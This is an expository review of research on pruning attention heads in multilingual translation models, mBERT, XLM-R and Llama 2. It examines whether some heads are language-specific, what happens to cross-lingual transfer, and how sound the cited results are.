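Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Transformer Attention for Multilingual Translation*, pruned one model separately for six translation directions, between English and each of German, French and Romanian. For each direction, they first trained the shared model further on that direction alone, then pruned it with the gates and penalty that Voita and colleagues had used. This left between 49 and 64 of the model's 144 heads, and average BLEU fell by only 0.28. Forty-five heads remained in all six directions, whereas fewer than one would be expected if each direction had kept its heads at random.

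This agrees with Kim and colleagues, and it also holds for translation from English. But the three other languages are all European, and the model kept training during pruning, so some heads took over functions of others. Translation from English kept slightly more heads (53 to 64) than translation into English (49 to 54). English to German kept the most, 19 more than the shared 45.

A head that several languages use can also do different work in each, which a ranking by importance alone cannot show. Zhang and colleagues checked how often an encoder head puts its largest weight on the object of a verb. Head 2,2 did so for 65% of verbs in the English-to-German model but only 6% in the German-to-English model, where head 4,2 did so for 46%.

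Gong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Pay Better Attention to Attention*, trained a model to choose its heads by language. Each layer has eight heads, and each language uses four of them. The model learns a score for each combination of language and head. In the better of their two designs, the heads form four pairs, and each language uses the higher-scoring head from each pair. Languages that use the same head share its weights, while those that use different heads no longer interfere with each other there.

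They tested this on translation between English and 14 other languages. Choosing encoder heads by source language raised the average BLEU score for translation into English from 22.8 to 23.5. Choosing decoder heads by target language raised the average for translation out of English from 20.1 to 21.0. Languages with more than 10 million sentence pairs gained more than the others (1.4 against 0.4 out of English). The ordinary model used for comparison had only four heads per layer, so some of the gain may come from the other model's extra weights. Choosing cross-attention heads by language brought no big improvement, which is surprising because Chiang and colleagues found that the rankings of these heads varied a lot in translation out of English.

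Gong and colleagues show that a translation model can benefit from language-specific heads when its design allows for them. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that ordinary training produces few such heads, at least when the output is English. The gains are also modest, at 0.7 and 0.9 BLEU, so sharing all heads lowers these models' scores only slightly.

### Language-specific parts other than heads

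Kim and colleagues suggested looking at units smaller than a head. *Learning Language Specific Sub-network for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) does this for single weights. It continues training a shared model on each language pair separately, which tends to enlarge the weights that matter for that pair and shrink the others. This produces a mask for each pair that marks the weights it uses. The masks allow a head to be partly shared and partly specific to a pair, which a single score per head cannot capture.

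Neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks, show the same contrast between reading and writing as the heads. *Neuron Specialization* (2024) compared the sets of neurons that a translation model uses for different languages. The overlap between languages grew from the first encoder layer to the last and shrank through the decoder. The encoder seems to bring the languages into a common form, and the decoder has to separate them again to write each one.

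The largest version of NLLB-200 has 54.5 billion parameters and uses a mixture of experts, in which some layers contain many alternative feed-forward networks and send each token to a few of them. *Memory-efficient NLLB-200* (2022) reports that some of these experts are specific to a language, and that removing 80% of the experts without further training causes a negligible loss in translation quality. That is a much larger share than the 30% of heads in the model Kim and colleagues tested. But the two models are very different, and sending tokens to separate experts makes it easier for parts of a model to specialise by language than it is with ordinary attention heads.

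## Pruning multilingual BERT, tested in English and in other languages

*On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT* (Budhraja, Pande and colleagues, 2021) compared a standard set of English tests with tests in other languages on the same pruned model, which none of the translation studies did. On English tasks, pruning hurt the multilingual model about as much as an English-only model. With half its heads removed, the multilingual model lost more than twice as much accuracy in other languages as in English.

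### The model and the two tests

Multilingual BERT, or mBERT, has the same design as BERT, with 12 layers of 12 heads. Google trained it on Wikipedia in 104 languages to fill in words hidden from a text, so its heads can attend to text both before and after a word. Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, put the English Wikipedia at 15.5 GB and the Yoruba one at 10 MB. Google oversampled the languages with less text to compensate, but on the 30% of languages with the least text, the unpruned mBERT was still much worse at recognising names than an older kind of system.

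Researchers adapt such a model to a task by adding a small classifier and continuing training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Most labelled examples are in English, so they often fine-tune in English and then run the model on other languages. This is called cross-lingual transfer.

Budhraja and colleagues took their English tests from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). They used four of the tasks: MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?), QQP (do two questions ask the same thing?), QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) and SST-2 (is a film review positive?).

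The test in other languages was XNLI, in which the model decides, as in MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "You can leave" follows from "You don't have to stay there". For *XNLI* (2018), Conneau, Lample and colleagues collected 7,500 English pairs and paid professional translators to put them into 14 other languages. Two bilingual annotators, who labelled 100 pairs in both English and French, matched the original label on 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones, so translation changed few answers, at least in French. Budhraja and colleagues used the development set, which has 2,500 pairs per language (*Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond*, 2018). At an accuracy of 65%, the standard error for one language is about one percentage point.

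### The drop at 50% and 90%

Budhraja and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the heads at random, with three random draws at each level. They then fine-tuned the pruned model on English data for ten epochs (passes over the training data) and measured its accuracy. For XNLI, they fine-tuned on MNLI and tested the model on the translations without training it in those languages. The table shows the drop as a percentage of the unpruned model's accuracy. The BERT rows are calculated from the scores in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads* (Budhraja, Pande and colleagues, 2020), which used the same procedure.

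| Model and test | 50% of heads removed | 90% of heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, four English tasks | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| BERT, MNLI only | 0.8% | 10.3% |
| mBERT, four English tasks | about 2% | about 7.5% |
| mBERT, XNLI, average over languages | about 5% | 10–15% |

Judged only on the English tasks, mBERT can lose heads as safely as BERT, but the XNLI row shows that this doesn't hold in other languages. The difference hardly matters up to 25% pruning, because XNLI accuracy falls by only about 2.5%.

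Some of the gap at 90% pruning may come from the task. BERT's English accuracy on MNLI fell by 10.3%, which is within the XNLI range, while smaller losses on QQP and SST-2 reduced the average loss on GLUE. The task is a poor explanation for the gap at 50%, where BERT lost only 0.8% on MNLI. The fairest comparison would be between English XNLI and each of the other languages.

Budhraja and colleagues had expected mBERT to do worse than BERT in English too, because its 144 heads have to serve 104 languages. A different experiment suggests that the number of heads does not limit such a model. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) describes two-language models trained on Russian and on English in disguised characters. The models had between 1 and 24 heads per layer but the same number of parameters. On XNLI the accuracy gap between the two languages stayed between 12 and 16 points,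 with no clear trend, so a model trained with one head per layer can transfer about as well as one trained with 12. This result does not apply to removing heads from a trained model, because its other parts have come to depend on them.

### Which layers matter for which languages

In a second set of experiments, Budhraja and colleagues removed every head in chosen layers, leaving only the feed-forward networks there. On the four English tasks, mBERT's average accuracy was 86.4% without the heads of the top six layers, 85.9% without those of the bottom six and 84.6% without those of the middle six. Accuracy was higher when they removed the heads of every second layer instead, averaging 86.6% for one set of alternate layers and 87.3% for the other. BERT also did worst without the heads of its middle layers, and did about equally well without those of the top or the bottom layers.

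XNLI gave a different picture. The bottom layers mattered more than the top ones for every language, and for most languages the middle layers were no longer the most sensitive. Budhraja and colleagues compared the two ends of the model by a difference:

d = drop without the heads of the bottom k layers − drop without the heads of the top k layers

They sorted the languages into four groups, three by word order and one by how words are built. The difference d was smallest for subject-verb-object (SVO) languages such as English, then rose through subject-object-verb (SOV), verb-subject-object (VSO) and agglutinative languages, which string many meaningful pieces together into one word, as in Turkish *evlerimizde*, "in our houses". When they sorted the languages by the size of their Wikipedia instead, d was largest for those with the smallest Wikipedias. For the top layers, the order of the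 four groups was reversed, so these layers mattered most for SVO languages.

Their explanation is that the bottom layers hold the information that connects languages, while the top layers adapt to the task in the language used for fine-tuning. To support this, they measured the entropy of each remaining head's attention weights, which is high when a head spreads its weight over many tokens. In a model with 90% of its heads removed, one epoch of fine-tuning changed the entropy by 0.176 in the top layers, 0.047 in the bottom layers and 0.042 in the middle ones.

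The first half of this explanation has good independent support. In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) replaced the weights of two mBERT layers at a time with random numbers, fine-tuned the model and tested it in the same language and in others. With English training data, resetting layers 1 and 2 lowered scores on parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence) by 0.96 points in English and by an average of 15.77 points in other languages. Name recognition scores fell by 2.66 and 8.28 points. They also checked whether the loss would be as large on any unfamiliar text. With the same two layers reset, parsing scores fell by 0.91 points on English literature and by 5.82 points on French translations of English sentences.

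When Muller and colleagues reset layers 11 and 12 of multilingual BERT, English parsing changed by −0.09 points and parsing in other languages by +1.00, so the pretrained weights in the top layers hardly mattered for either. They reset whole layers, including the feed-forward networks, and averaged over all target languages, so their result doesn't rule out a small advantage for languages like English.

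### Word order, word structure and training data

The four groups differ in the size of their Wikipedias as well as in grammar. The table lists the eleven XNLI languages that Budhraja and colleagues used, with sizes from Wu and Dredze.

| Group in the study | Languages and size of Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| SVO | English 15.5 GB; Spanish and German 2.8–5.7 GB; Chinese 1.4–2.8 GB; Vietnamese 0.35–0.71 GB |
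| SOV | Greek 0.18–0.35 GB; Hindi and Urdu 0.09–0.18 GB |
| VSO | Arabic 0.71–1.4 GB |
| Agglutinative | Turkish 0.35–0.71 GB; Swahili 0.02–0.04 GB |

The SVO group contains all the languages with the most text, as well as English, the language of the fine-tuning data. Budhraja and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that SVO and high-resource languages overlap. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) likewise reports that the amount of pretraining text in a language was highly correlated with its grammatical similarity to the training language, and that the amount of text predicted transfer better. According to the literature review in *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026), closeness between languages is an inconsistent predictor of transfer, and its effect varies from task to task.

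The amount of training data alone can't explain the order, though, because Arabic has more Wikipedia text than Greek, Hindi or Urdu, yet its d was larger than theirs. But Arabic is the only language in its group, so anything specific to Arabic, or to its XNLI translation, would look like an effect of word order. Comparing Vietnamese with Turkish would be more informative because their Wikipedias are similar in size, but Budhraja and colleagues report only group averages.

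The groups are also hard to defend linguistically. Greek has flexible word order, and linguists don't usually class it as SOV. Word order probably doesn't explain why the agglutinative group was so sensitive, since Turkish has SOV order, like Hindi, and Swahili has SVO order, like English. Word structure could plausibly matter, since a tokenizer cuts long words into many pieces that heads in the bottom layers may have to join. But half of the evidence for this comes from Swahili, which also has by far the least training text.

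### What random pruning and retraining leave out

Random pruning measures how well a model copes with losing an average set of heads, but it doesn't identify particular heads. At 50%, each draw removes 72 of the 144 heads, so a head that serves only Swahili is removed in some draws and kept in others, and averaging the results hides its effect. The layer experiments can at best narrow the search to the 12 heads in a layer. They show that the heads needed for distant languages are more often in the bottom layers, but not whether a few of those heads are specialised or many each contribute a little.

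Fine-tuning after pruning hides some of the damage, as it did for Voita and colleagues, and *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) gives the same warning. Here, ten epochs on English data teach the remaining heads to handle English again, while any improvement in Swahili has to come indirectly. Part of the gap between GLUE and XNLI could therefore come from the language of the fine-tuning data, and the Swahili loss might have been smaller if the researchers had also fine-tuned on Swahili examples.

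Budhraja and colleagues also report that the pruned models reached 93% of their final XNLI accuracy after one epoch, which they describe as recovery. But the added classifier starts untrained, so even an unpruned model would begin near chance. The figure shows that fine-tuning works quickly, but it is weak evidence of how much damage pruning did.

### Ranking heads in one language and pruning for another

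In *Contributions of Transformer Attention Heads in Multi- and Cross-lingual Tasks*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ranked attention heads on English and tested whether the lowest-ranked ones could be removed without harming performance in other languages. They tested mBERT and XLM-R, a later model of the same size that Facebook trained on web text in 100 languages. They used three tasks that label every word: part-of-speech tagging, name recognition, and slot filling, which picks out details such as the destination in a flight request. Each task covered nine languages.

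The researchers fine-tuned multilingual BERT in one language and computed a gradient score for each head on held-out text in that language. They then removed the lowest-ranked head and fine-tuned again, repeating this with the lowest two heads, and so on up to 12. They tested the pruned models in another language, either with no training data in that language or with some.

Pruning usually improved scores slightly. Part-of-speech scores rose in 88 of 96 comparisons. The average gain in F1 (a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall) was 0.91 points for mBERT and 1.78 for XLM-R without training data in the target language, and 0.15 and 0.17 with it. Scores also rose in 77 of 96 comparisons for name recognition and 31 of 34 for slot filling. The gains had no consistent relation to the distance between the source and target languages. Ma and colleagues conclude that the important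 heads are shared across languages.

They report the best score from up to 12 attempts, which favours the pruned model. If the attempts were independent and differed only by chance, the best of 12 would average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. They also fixed the order of the training examples, which makes a run repeatable but doesn't show how much the score would change with a different order. Still, luck probably doesn't explain the whole result. When they removed random heads from mBERT and again kept the best of 12 attempts, F1 fell in 27 of 32 comparisons, so the gradient scores did find heads that the model could do without.

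These random removals also did more harm when the model had no training data in the target language, as when it is fine-tuned only in English. In part-of-speech tagging, they lowered F1 by an average of 0.64 points without such data and 0.12 points with some. Target-language data helped less in name recognition, where the average losses were 1.24 and 0.96 points.

Ma and colleagues also ranked the heads separately in each language and correlated the rankings. For XLM-R the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.98 on all three tasks. For mBERT they were lower, mostly between 0.65 and 0.9, and the highest-ranked heads were largely the same across languages, with more variation further down. The correlations were unusually low for Urdu in name recognition (0.38 to 0.66) and Turkish in slot filling (0.62 to 0.72). Urdu's correlations in part-of-speech tagging were in the usual range, at 0.69 to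 0.82, so its low figures may reflect its name-recognition dataset, which has 289,741 training examples against 800 for Japanese. Turkish appears in only one task, so its figures can't be compared across tasks in the same way.

One result in the paper suggests a language-specific head, although Ma and colleagues don't discuss it. As a control, they removed the heads that ranked highest in English. For seven target languages without training data, part-of-speech F1 changed by between +0.03 and −1.78 points, but for Japanese it fell by 22.29, from 44.73. This too is the best score from 12 attempts, the first of which removed only the top-ranked head. If the number is right, removing that one head lowered F1 by at least 22 points in Japanese and by almost nothing in Chinese. The result comes from a single run, and the effect vanished when the model had Japanese training data (−0.05), so the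 experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The two papers' results are compatible, although their conclusions seem to differ. Ma and colleagues removed at most 12 heads, or 8% of the total, and Budhraja and colleagues also found little damage when pruning up to 25% of heads. Small, careful pruning based on English seems safe for most of these languages after fine-tuning. Neither study shows what happens when someone ranks the heads on English and then removes half of them.

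Removing even 8% of the heads can hurt a particular task. Do, Saran and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning for Performance*, fine-tuned mBERT with some extra layers for Konkani, an Indian language with few digital resources, and removed the 12 heads whose gradient score was zero. Accuracy at spotting idioms rose from 82% to 83%, but accuracy at spotting metaphors fell from 88% to 78%. The metaphor test had only 40 sentences, so the fall amounts to four more mistakes. This is weak evidence that the removed heads mattered, although their scores of zero implied that they should not.

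## XLM-R and a head that helped only in Swahili

Ma and colleagues often saw scores rise after they removed low-ranked heads, so some heads may do more harm than good. But they retrained the model after every removal, which may have produced part of the gain. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, looked for harmful heads in one of the same models, XLM-R Base, without retraining it. They scored its 144 heads in 15 languages and found one that helped in Swahili and hurt in the other 14. The revised conference version, Held and Yang (2023), gives the same accuracy figures but describes the Swahili head more cautiously.

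### Interference between languages

When a model of fixed size learns more languages, its performance in each tends to fall, an effect researchers call interference. *Interference Matrix* (Alastruey, Janeiro et al., 2025) measured it in small two-layer encoders trained on 83 languages, one at a time and in every possible pair, with a million sentences per language. Adding a second language raised the loss on the first in all but one of the 6,806 combinations. The exception was Bosnian, which benefited slightly from Croatian.

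One explanation is that the languages compete for the model's limited capacity, in which case the remedy is a bigger model. Held and Yang doubted this because researchers can remove many parts of a trained transformer with little loss in performance. They proposed instead that some heads learn patterns specific to one language and add noise when the model reads another. Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, had already found language-specific parameters and suggested them as a possible cause of interference, but their remedy was to add language-specific layers. If the noise explanation is right, removing the heads that cause it should improve the model without adding anything.

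### The Shapley value of a head

The gradient score can't identify such heads, because its absolute value is large for helpful and harmful heads alike. Held and Yang used the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are the heads and the proceeds are the model's accuracy:

V(S) = M(S) − M(∅)

φ(h) = average over all orderings of [V(S ∪ {h}) − V(S)]

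M(S) is the accuracy when only the heads in the set S are on, and M(∅) is the accuracy with every head off. For each ordering of the heads, S contains the heads that come before h. The calculation switches the heads on one at a time, measures the change in accuracy when h comes on, and averages that change over all orderings.

Two invented models with two heads each show how this works.

| Heads switched on | Accuracy, redundant heads | Accuracy, one harmful head |
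|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% |
| A only | 73% | 73% |
| B only | 73% | 35% |
| A and B | 73% | 69% |

In the model with redundant heads, whichever head is turned on first adds 40 points and the other adds nothing. Each head comes first in one of the two orderings, so its average contribution is (40 + 0) / 2 = 20 points. Single-head ablation would have given both heads a score of zero.

In the other model, switching on A first adds 40 points, and then switching on B subtracts 4. In the reverse order, B adds 2 and A adds 34. A's value is therefore (40 + 34) / 2 = 37 and B's is (−4 + 2) / 2 = −1. B counts as harmful, although it helps a little when it is the only head on. In both models the values add up to the total gain from using all the heads, which is 40 points in the first and 36 in the second.

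### Making the calculation affordable

With 144 heads there are 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁴³, so nobody can compute the exact values. Held and Yang estimated them from a random sample of orderings. For each ordering, they started with the full model and switched heads off one by one, recording the change in accuracy each time.

They also stopped each ordering once fewer than half the heads remained. This halves the computation and focuses it on nearly complete models, which is sensible for someone who wants to remove a few heads. But it loses some of the advantage over single-head ablation. A head with one perfect backup should get credit in the half of all orderings where the backup is removed first. If only the first half of each ordering counts, the backup has been removed first in only about a quarter of the measured cases. The values also no longer add up to the total gain, although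 Held and Yang cite that property as an advantage over the gradient score.

The third saving is to stop measuring a head once its sign is clear. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) introduced a similar rule for finding the most important neurons in a network, with further measurements only for neurons that might or might not belong in the top group. Held and Yang moved the dividing line to zero. They computed how far the average of t measurements could plausibly be from the true value μ:

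|average − μ| ≤ σ · √(2 ln(3/δ) / t) + 3R · ln(3/δ) / t

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measurements, R is the largest range they could have (set to 1) and δ is the accepted risk of error (set to 0.1). When this margin is smaller than the size of the average, the head is clearly helpful or harmful. The method then prunes every clearly harmful head, which also determines how many heads to remove.

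This margin covers only the random choice of orderings, not the choice of test sentences, and Held and Yang used just 512 sentences per language. They found the same harmful heads in three separate runs, but if all three used the same sentences, the agreement between runs is weak evidence that other sentences would give the same heads.

The calculation took several days on one graphics card and used 3.27 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, about 98 times the 3.33 × 10¹⁴ used for the gradient score. This seems low for the rule as printed. With R = 1, the second term alone requires more than 1,000 measurements to tell whether a head that changes accuracy by one point helps or hurts. If the gradient score used the same 512 sentences, 98 times as many operations would be enough for only about 300 runs over them, or two per head. The code may have used a looser margin, or the gradient figure may cover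 more text.

To save computing time, Held and Yang recommend first using the gradient score to find the heads that matter, whether they help or harm, and then using Shapley values to find which of them do harm. The later gradient score of Liu and colleagues takes much less computation, but it identifies only helpful heads.

### Fifteen languages and one outlier

Held and Yang fine-tuned XLM-R Base on English data only, once for XNLI and once for part-of-speech tagging. For each language, they then computed the heads' Shapley values, using accuracy on the 512 sentences or sentence pairs as M. XNLI uses the same sentence pairs translated into each language, so the content is the same across languages. The tagging texts come from separate collections that differ in content and cover 13 of the 15 languages (not Swahili or Thai).

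On XNLI, many heads had values close to zero in every language. The head rankings correlated strongly between all the languages except Swahili, whose ranking agreed least with the English one. The fifth head of layer 6 (head 6,5) had a positive value in Swahili but a strongly negative one in the other 14 languages, where it was always one of the two most harmful heads.

They also looked for language-general heads, defined as those in the top 20 for every language, and found four. The highest-ranked, head 2,9, links words in the first sentence of a pair to near-synonyms in the second, which helps in judging whether one sentence follows from the other and requires no knowledge of a language's grammar. In the 2022 version only two heads qualified, and the highest-ranked was head 4,8, which showed the same synonym pattern. The list may have changed because the stopping rule ends the measurements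 of a helpful head as soon as the sign of its effect is clear, so the order among helpful heads is only approximate.

### Pruning with each language's own scores

Held and Yang removed four to nine heads per language and tested the model on about 5,000 new sentence pairs. XNLI accuracy rose by 1.59 points on average, and the gain was statistically significant in 12 of the 15 languages. The table shows six of them, along with the result of pruning by English scores.

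| Language | No heads removed | Own scores (number of heads removed) | English scores (4 heads removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.1% | 85.1% (4) | 85.1% |
| German | 76.8% | 78.3% (5) | 79.4% |
| Chinese | 73.5% | 77.2% (9) | 76.3% |
| Thai | 70.6% | 73.3% (7) | 73.1% |
| Urdu | 65.9% | 67.6% (6) | 68.4% |
| Swahili | 63.4% | 63.8% (5) | 63.3% |
| Average of all 15 | 73.6% | 75.2% | 75.2% |

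Removing the same number of heads at random lowered accuracy by an average of 3.5 points, a large loss for 3% to 6% of the heads. Budhraja and colleagues removed a quarter of multilingual BERT's heads at random and lost only about 2.5% on XNLI, but they fine-tuned the model after pruning it. Although the models differ, the comparison suggests that fine-tuning can hide most of the damage.

Choosing heads by the gradient score raised accuracy by about 0.4 points on average. It matched the Shapley values in Chinese and Hindi but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points in Greek. Held and Yang also removed heads one after another until few were left. Over the whole range, the Shapley ranking was only 0.6 points better on average than the gradient ranking. Its lead reached 12.2 points when the model was at 44% of its capacity. The gradient ranking was better once more than 80% of the heads were gone, though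 by then neither model did much better than chance. For someone who wants a smaller model, 0.6 points is a small gain for a hundred times as much computation. The Shapley values are more useful for finding the few heads that do harm.

The tagging results were less even. Seven of the 13 languages, including English, had no harmful heads. The other six improved by 3.4 points on average, mostly because of Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. The remaining five gained between 1.3 and 2.2 points.

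Removing 18 heads at random raised Chinese accuracy to 55.3%, so about 5 of the 12 points gained came from having fewer heads, regardless of which ones were removed. A shortage of training data doesn't seem to explain this, because XLM-R had more than 60 GiB of Chinese text. The small models that Alastruey and colleagues trained also fitted Chinese badly, even though every language had the same number of sentences. Something about Chinese text, or the way the tokenizer splits it, may make it hard for these models, but neither experiment identifies the cause.

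### Pruning with English scores

The last column of the table gives the results when Held and Yang scored the heads on English and removed the same four in every language. The average gain was again 1.59 points, so scoring each language separately brought no benefit on average. German and Urdu did better with the English scores, and Chinese did worse. Held and Yang think most of the gain comes from removing head 6,5, a head that harms nearly all of these languages.

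In Arabic, Bulgarian, Spanish, French, Hindi and Russian, the two methods gave the same accuracy to a tenth of a point, although five to seven heads were removed using the language's own scores and only four using the English scores. The extra heads may have hardly mattered. But removing them should have changed the accuracy slightly in at least some of the six languages, so figures from one table may also have ended up in the other by mistake.

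Pruning by English scores helped in every language except Swahili, where accuracy fell from 63.4% to 63.3%. That is about five sentence pairs out of 5,010, so removing the head that supposedly helped in Swahili did no measurable harm. But pruning also removed three other heads, and removing them may have offset a small loss.

In tagging, the English scores were useless for the opposite reason, because every head had a positive value. A researcher who looked only at English would have pruned no heads and missed the 12-point gain in Chinese. The errors that pruning could fix don't show up in English, where the model already tags 95.7% of words correctly.

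These results also weaken the idea that the harmful heads are specialised for other languages. If head 6,5 added noise whenever the model read a language other than Swahili, it should have harmed tagging too, but none of the heads did so in English, German, Spanish or four other languages. The tagging model was fine-tuned differently, so its head 6,5 isn't quite the same head. Still, the harm on XNLI could come from interference between languages, from what the head learned during fine-tuning on that task, or from a clash between its original function and the task.

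### What the Swahili head attends to

Held and Yang first looked at head 6,5's attention on a few examples to find out what it does. In one Swahili pair, it connected *ishi* in "Mimi Huishi" with *ishi* in "Ninaishi", which both mean "I live". The 2022 version of their paper presents this as the head's distinctive behaviour in Swahili. The 2023 version calls *ishi* an incorrectly tokenized suffix and adds that the pattern is rare in their examples. But *ishi* is the verb stem meaning "live", and the prefixes mark whether the verb is habitual or present. So the head matched two words with the same meaning, much as head 2,9 does in every language.

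They then tested the head on all the sentences, using an idea from Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019). *What Does BERT Look At?* suggested that a head attends to a separator token when its function doesn't apply to the current word. XLM-R, like BERT, inserts separators between the two sentences of a pair and at the end. In the English BERT, Clark and colleagues found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to these tokens. Most of their texts were 128 tokens long and contained two separators, which would get only about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly. One head, for example, links direct objects to their verbs, but for most words that are not nouns it attends to the separator instead. From layer 5 upwards, changing the amount of attention on separators also hardly affected the loss.

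Held and Yang counted the inputs in which every token put most of its attention on separators. For head 6,5, this was 56% of the Swahili inputs and an average of 41% in the other languages, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If this pattern means the head is idle, then head 6,5 is idle more often in Swahili than in the other languages, even though Swahili is the only language where it seems to help.

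Held and Yang explain this by saying that the head serves a rare pattern in Swahili, possibly a result of poor tokenization, and that it is active more often in the other languages, where it adds noise. This is consistent with the numbers, but if the head does harm when active, being active less often would only bring its value in Swahili closer to zero, not above it. The positive value must come from the 44% of Swahili inputs in which the head is active, about 225 of the 512 if the sample is typical. A one-point effect on accuracy is about five of the 512 inputs, so the sign may depend on a handful of them. The XNLI development set has about 2,500 pairs per language, enough for four separate samples of 512, and repeating the calculation on each would show whether the sign holds.

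The separator test is less likely to count long inputs as idle, because a single token that attends to something else disqualifies the whole input. If each token had an independent 98% chance of attending to a separator, 57% of 28-token inputs would pass, but only 41% of 44-token inputs. This probably doesn't explain the Swahili result, because inputs in the other languages also differ in length, yet their figures are close together.

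It is less certain that attention to separators means the same thing in a fine-tuned XLM-R as in the English BERT. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports that fine-tuning changes how much attention the special tokens get, depending on the task. It also reports that their share shrinks after accounting for the size of the attended vectors, since a large weight on a very small vector adds little to a head's output. In later text-generating models, the tokens that collect the attention of idle heads also vary. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that these are the start marker and the first delimiter in Llama 2 7B, but only the start marker in Llama 3.1 8B. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) found that the average weight on the first token was not enough to identify removable heads outside the Llama and GPT-2 families. A more direct test would be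 to switch off head 6,5 alone and compare the Swahili answers on the "idle" inputs with those on the others.

### Swahili, its training data and its translations

Swahili has the least training text of the 15 languages. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), which introduced XLM-R, lists 1.6 GiB for Swahili, 5.7 GiB for Urdu, 20.2 GiB for Hindi and 300.8 GiB for English. Swahili is also the only Bantu language in the set. Its verbs pack the subject and the tense into prefixes, which a tokenizer with little Swahili data may cut in the wrong places. Held and Yang say they can't tell whether the language or the amount of data is responsible.

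Like Swahili, Turkish builds long words from many pieces, but it has 20.9 GiB of text and its ranking agrees with the rest, so word structure alone doesn't explain the Swahili result. Urdu has the second-smallest amount of text, 5.7 GiB, and isn't an outlier either. If the amount of data is the cause, the effect must begin below that amount. Swahili is the only language in that range, so there is nothing to compare it with.

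The test data may also be partly responsible. Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, compared XNLI's professional translations with machine translations of the same English sentences. An XLM-R model fine-tuned on English scored 72.7% on the professional Swahili version and 77.3% on Google's. They then translated both versions back into English, so that the model's knowledge of Swahili no longer mattered. The model then scored 71.9% on the professional version and 83.6% on Google's. In French the same comparison gave 83.7% and 86.6%.

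Part of the Swahili gap could come from machine translation being more literal, and so easier to translate back. But when native speakers relabelled 200 pairs in each of three languages, their labels matched the originals on 90.5% of the English pairs, 66.5% of the Hindi pairs and only 60% of the Urdu pairs. Real errors are therefore common in at least Hindi and Urdu. Agrawal and colleagues did not relabel the Swahili pairs.

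Wrong labels distort Shapley values because a head gets credit for pushing the model towards a wrong answer that matches the label. This could have given head 6,5 a positive value in Swahili. But Urdu's translations seem about as bad as Swahili's, and the head is still clearly harmful in Urdu, so bad labels are unlikely to be the only cause.

To separate the effect of the language from that of the amount of data, one could retrain XLM-R with, say, only 1.6 GiB of Thai and see whether Thai becomes an outlier too. Equal amounts of text may not be enough for a fair comparison, though. In experiments by Alastruey and colleagues, every language had a million sentences, but low-resource languages still lost more than others when a second language was added to the training. They attribute this mainly to the lower quality of the text available in those languages.

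## Llama 2: heads for code and for text that is not English

The experiments so far used translation models or encoders, and Held and Yang fine-tuned their encoder on English before scoring its heads. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) studied a large general-purpose model, Llama 2-7B, without further training. The model has 32 layers of 32 heads, and Meta trained it mostly on English text. Some heads that scored very low on English web text were among the most important for arithmetic, and others stood out on code or on non-English text. Ferrando and Voita found no heads specific to a single language.

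### Scoring a head by its closeness to the total

At each position, the running vector after an attention block is the sum of the running vector before it and many smaller pieces, one for each head and each position that the head draws on. Ferrando and Voita score each piece by how close it lies to that sum. If y is the total and z is one piece, then

proximity(z) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

importance(z) = proximity(z) / sum of the proximities of all pieces

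‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in y. The importances at one position in one layer add up to 1, and a head's importance there is the sum of the importances of its pieces.

This example uses two-number vectors and two invented heads, each drawing on a single position. The total is (6, 4), so ‖y‖ is 10.

| Piece | Vector | Distance from the total | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
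| Running vector before the block | (6, 2) | 2 | 8 | 0.73 |
| Head A | (2, 1) | 7 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Head B | (−2, 1) | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The two heads add vectors of the same size. Head A pushes both numbers towards the total, so it scores 0.27. Head B lowers the first number by 2 and raises the second by 1, so on balance it pushes against the total and scores zero.

### How the score differs from ablation

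Removing either head in the example would change the running vector by a total of 3. If a later layer depends on the first number staying low, removing B could do more damage than removing A. Proximity can also overstate a head's importance, because a head can add a large vector that no later layer uses. Proximity measures how much a head contributes to the running vector at that point, whereas ablation measures how much the model's predictions depend on that head. The proximity score also can't separate helpful heads from harmful ones.

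Ferrando and Voita's method needs only one forward pass and works on any text. On 50 example sentences, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on interventions. Because the method doesn't switch off any part of the model, self-repair can't distort the scores.

Ferrando and Voita first checked their method on GPT-2 Small, using a task in which the model must choose the right name to end a sentence. Earlier researchers had found the heads for this task by activation patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on a contrasting sentence. Ferrando and Voita's method found most of the same heads, along with several others that were active on almost every sentence. These extra heads disappeared from the results when they subtracted the results for sentences with three different names, where the task has no clear answer. A head can therefore score high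 on one kind of text because it is active on all text, so identifying specialised heads requires comparing different kinds of text.

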